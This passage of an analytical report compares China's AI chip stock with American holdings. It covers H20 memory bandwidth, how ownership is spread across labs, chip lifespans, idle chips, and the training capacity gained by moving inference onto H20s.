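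ChinaTalk's main point about training still holds, because 300,000 of the best chips in a few places are much more useful for one large run than weak chips spread around a country. Its argument about inference is that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic capacity would be wasted while the chips wait for memory, but this fails if the weak chips are H20s. An H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100 and far less arithmetic capacity, so it waits for memory less often. Huaweiopolis's 6.5 million H20s would have the memory bandwidth of 7.8 million H100s, compared with about 1.7 million for Nvidiana's entire stock.

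Huaweiopolis still wouldn't be better at every kind of inference. Li's Inference Performance Index reportedly rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s for agentic work. At that rate, Nvidiana's 300,000 newest chips alone would equal 7.5 million H100s. Although the two fleets have equal totals, Huaweiopolis might do better at generating text with models that suit the H20, and Nvidiana would probably do better at running agents.

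### Owners, age and idle chips

A national total also combines chips that are split among competing companies. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate lists five large Chinese labs: ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. If they shared all the H20s, H800s and A800s equally, each would have about 76,000 H100e in peak arithmetic, while xAI's Colossus data centre had about 276,000 H100e in June 2025. ChinaTalk argues that China could make up for weak chips only by concentrating them more than any American lab does, which is unlikely while its companies compete so strongly.

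Even China's large data centres are small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Dividing chips among companies matters less for inference than for training, although each company then needs its own spare capacity for busy periods.

Ownership data can also mislead readers about who benefits from the chips. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. A Chinese cloud company, for example, may own H20s that several smaller labs rent, so a lab that owns no chips isn't necessarily short of computing power.

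Chips also wear out or become too inefficient to run, but ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract failed chips. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. Sales of the A800 and H800 ended in October 2023, so a three-year life would retire them all by October 2026, while a six-year life would keep them in use until at least late 2028. Chinese owners have a strong reason to keep old chips running because chips are scarce. If all the A800s and H800s did retire, the capped chips' total would fall by 41% measured by peak arithmetic but only 10% measured by memory bandwidth, because the newer H20s provide most of the bandwidth. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, since Nvidia won't service them.

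Some chips that have left Nvidia's factories aren't in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites the Reuters report of the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. They amount to 600,000 H100e in peak arithmetic, more than all the foreign chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases. A revenue-based estimate would include any that Nvidia has already recorded as sold.

Idle chips matter less when comparing two countries. American companies also have chips in transit, in unfinished data centres and between training runs. If both countries use the same share of their chips, idleness cancels out of the ratio.

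### Moving H20s to inference

A company with a mixed fleet can move text generation to its H20s and free its stronger chips for training. Similarly, ChinaTalk argues in its demand-side estimate that China may have plenty of computing power for inference but still be short of the top chips it needs for training.

Suppose H800s are handling some inference while H20s are training. If they swap jobs and the amount of inference stays the same, training capacity rises by:

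gain = inference moved × (1 − H20's training factor ÷ H20's inference factor)

With a training factor of 0.15 and an inference factor of 0.3, moving 100,000 H100e of inference to H20s that had been used for training adds 50,000 H100e of training capacity. With an inference factor of 0.5, the gain is 70,000. If the H20s had been idle, the gain is the full 100,000.

China's stock shows how large the effect could be. If all 116,423 H800s did inference and all the H20s did training, the training capacity would be 224,000 H100e. At an inference factor of 0.3, about 388,000 H20s could do the H800s' inference instead. The remaining H20s and all the H800s would then provide 282,000 H100e for training, which is 26% more from the same chips with the same amount of inference.

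An additional H20 can therefore add more to training capacity by running inference than by training directly. It frees 0.3 of an H800 for training, twice the 0.15 H100e it would contribute itself. The benefit ends once no stronger chips are left on inference work. China bought nearly four times as many H20s as it would need to replace every H800, so only some of them could free up H800s. Smuggled H100s and Blackwells raise the limit, but only where their owner also has H20s or can rent them.
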